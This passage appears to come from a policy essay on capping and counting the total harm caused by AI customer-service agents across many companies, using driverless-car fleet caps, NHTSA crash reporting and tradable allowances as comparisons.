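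A shared count would also reveal changes sooner. One company at its ceiling expects less than one serious harm in 30 days, but fifty such companies together expect 41. If a new model version doubled the rate everywhere, the expected total would rise to about 82, and the change would be obvious within a month.

Existing vehicle rules show that a limit on each company can fail to limit the total. The 2,500-vehicle limit applies to each manufacturer, so 20 manufacturers could sell 50,000 exempted vehicles a year between them. The Washington bill would have limited each operator to 200 vehicles and the city to 800, but four operators could have filled that allowance and left no room for a safer newcomer. An earlier version let the transport department raise the operators' cap, but Rogers notes that raising it under the final version would have required a new law.

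Regulators could let companies trade shares of a total harm allowance, so that the shares go to the companies that value them most. Trading works best when one company's harm is similar to another's. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. A leaked medical record and a misdirected $1,000 payment are poor substitutes for each other, so any trading should at least stay within one failure class.

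Somebody has to count the total harm before anyone can limit it, but model suppliers, insurers, banks and regulators would each count only part of it. Model suppliers can see tool calls from many customers, but only for their own models, and they often can't see what happened afterwards. Insurers see claims from many operators but miss victims who never claim. Banks might notice a rise in misdirected payments, and European data protection authorities already receive reports of serious privacy breaches.

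Driverless cars come closest to having a complete count. NHTSA requires dozens of companies to report crashes. According to Covington, it opened an investigation into one of them, Avride, in May 2026 after reviewing the company's reports and video of several incidents in Texas. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would set crash reporting requirements by law and make manufacturers maintain a documented case for their vehicles' safety.

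Voluntary reporting would probably leave large gaps. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles after industry comments suggested that few companies would join. Ordinary customer service agents have no equivalent of the compulsory crash reports. A regulator that wanted similar reports would need operators to use the same failure classes, report their volume as well as their harms, and name the model version involved, so that it could tell 50 different mistakes from one mistake made 50 times.
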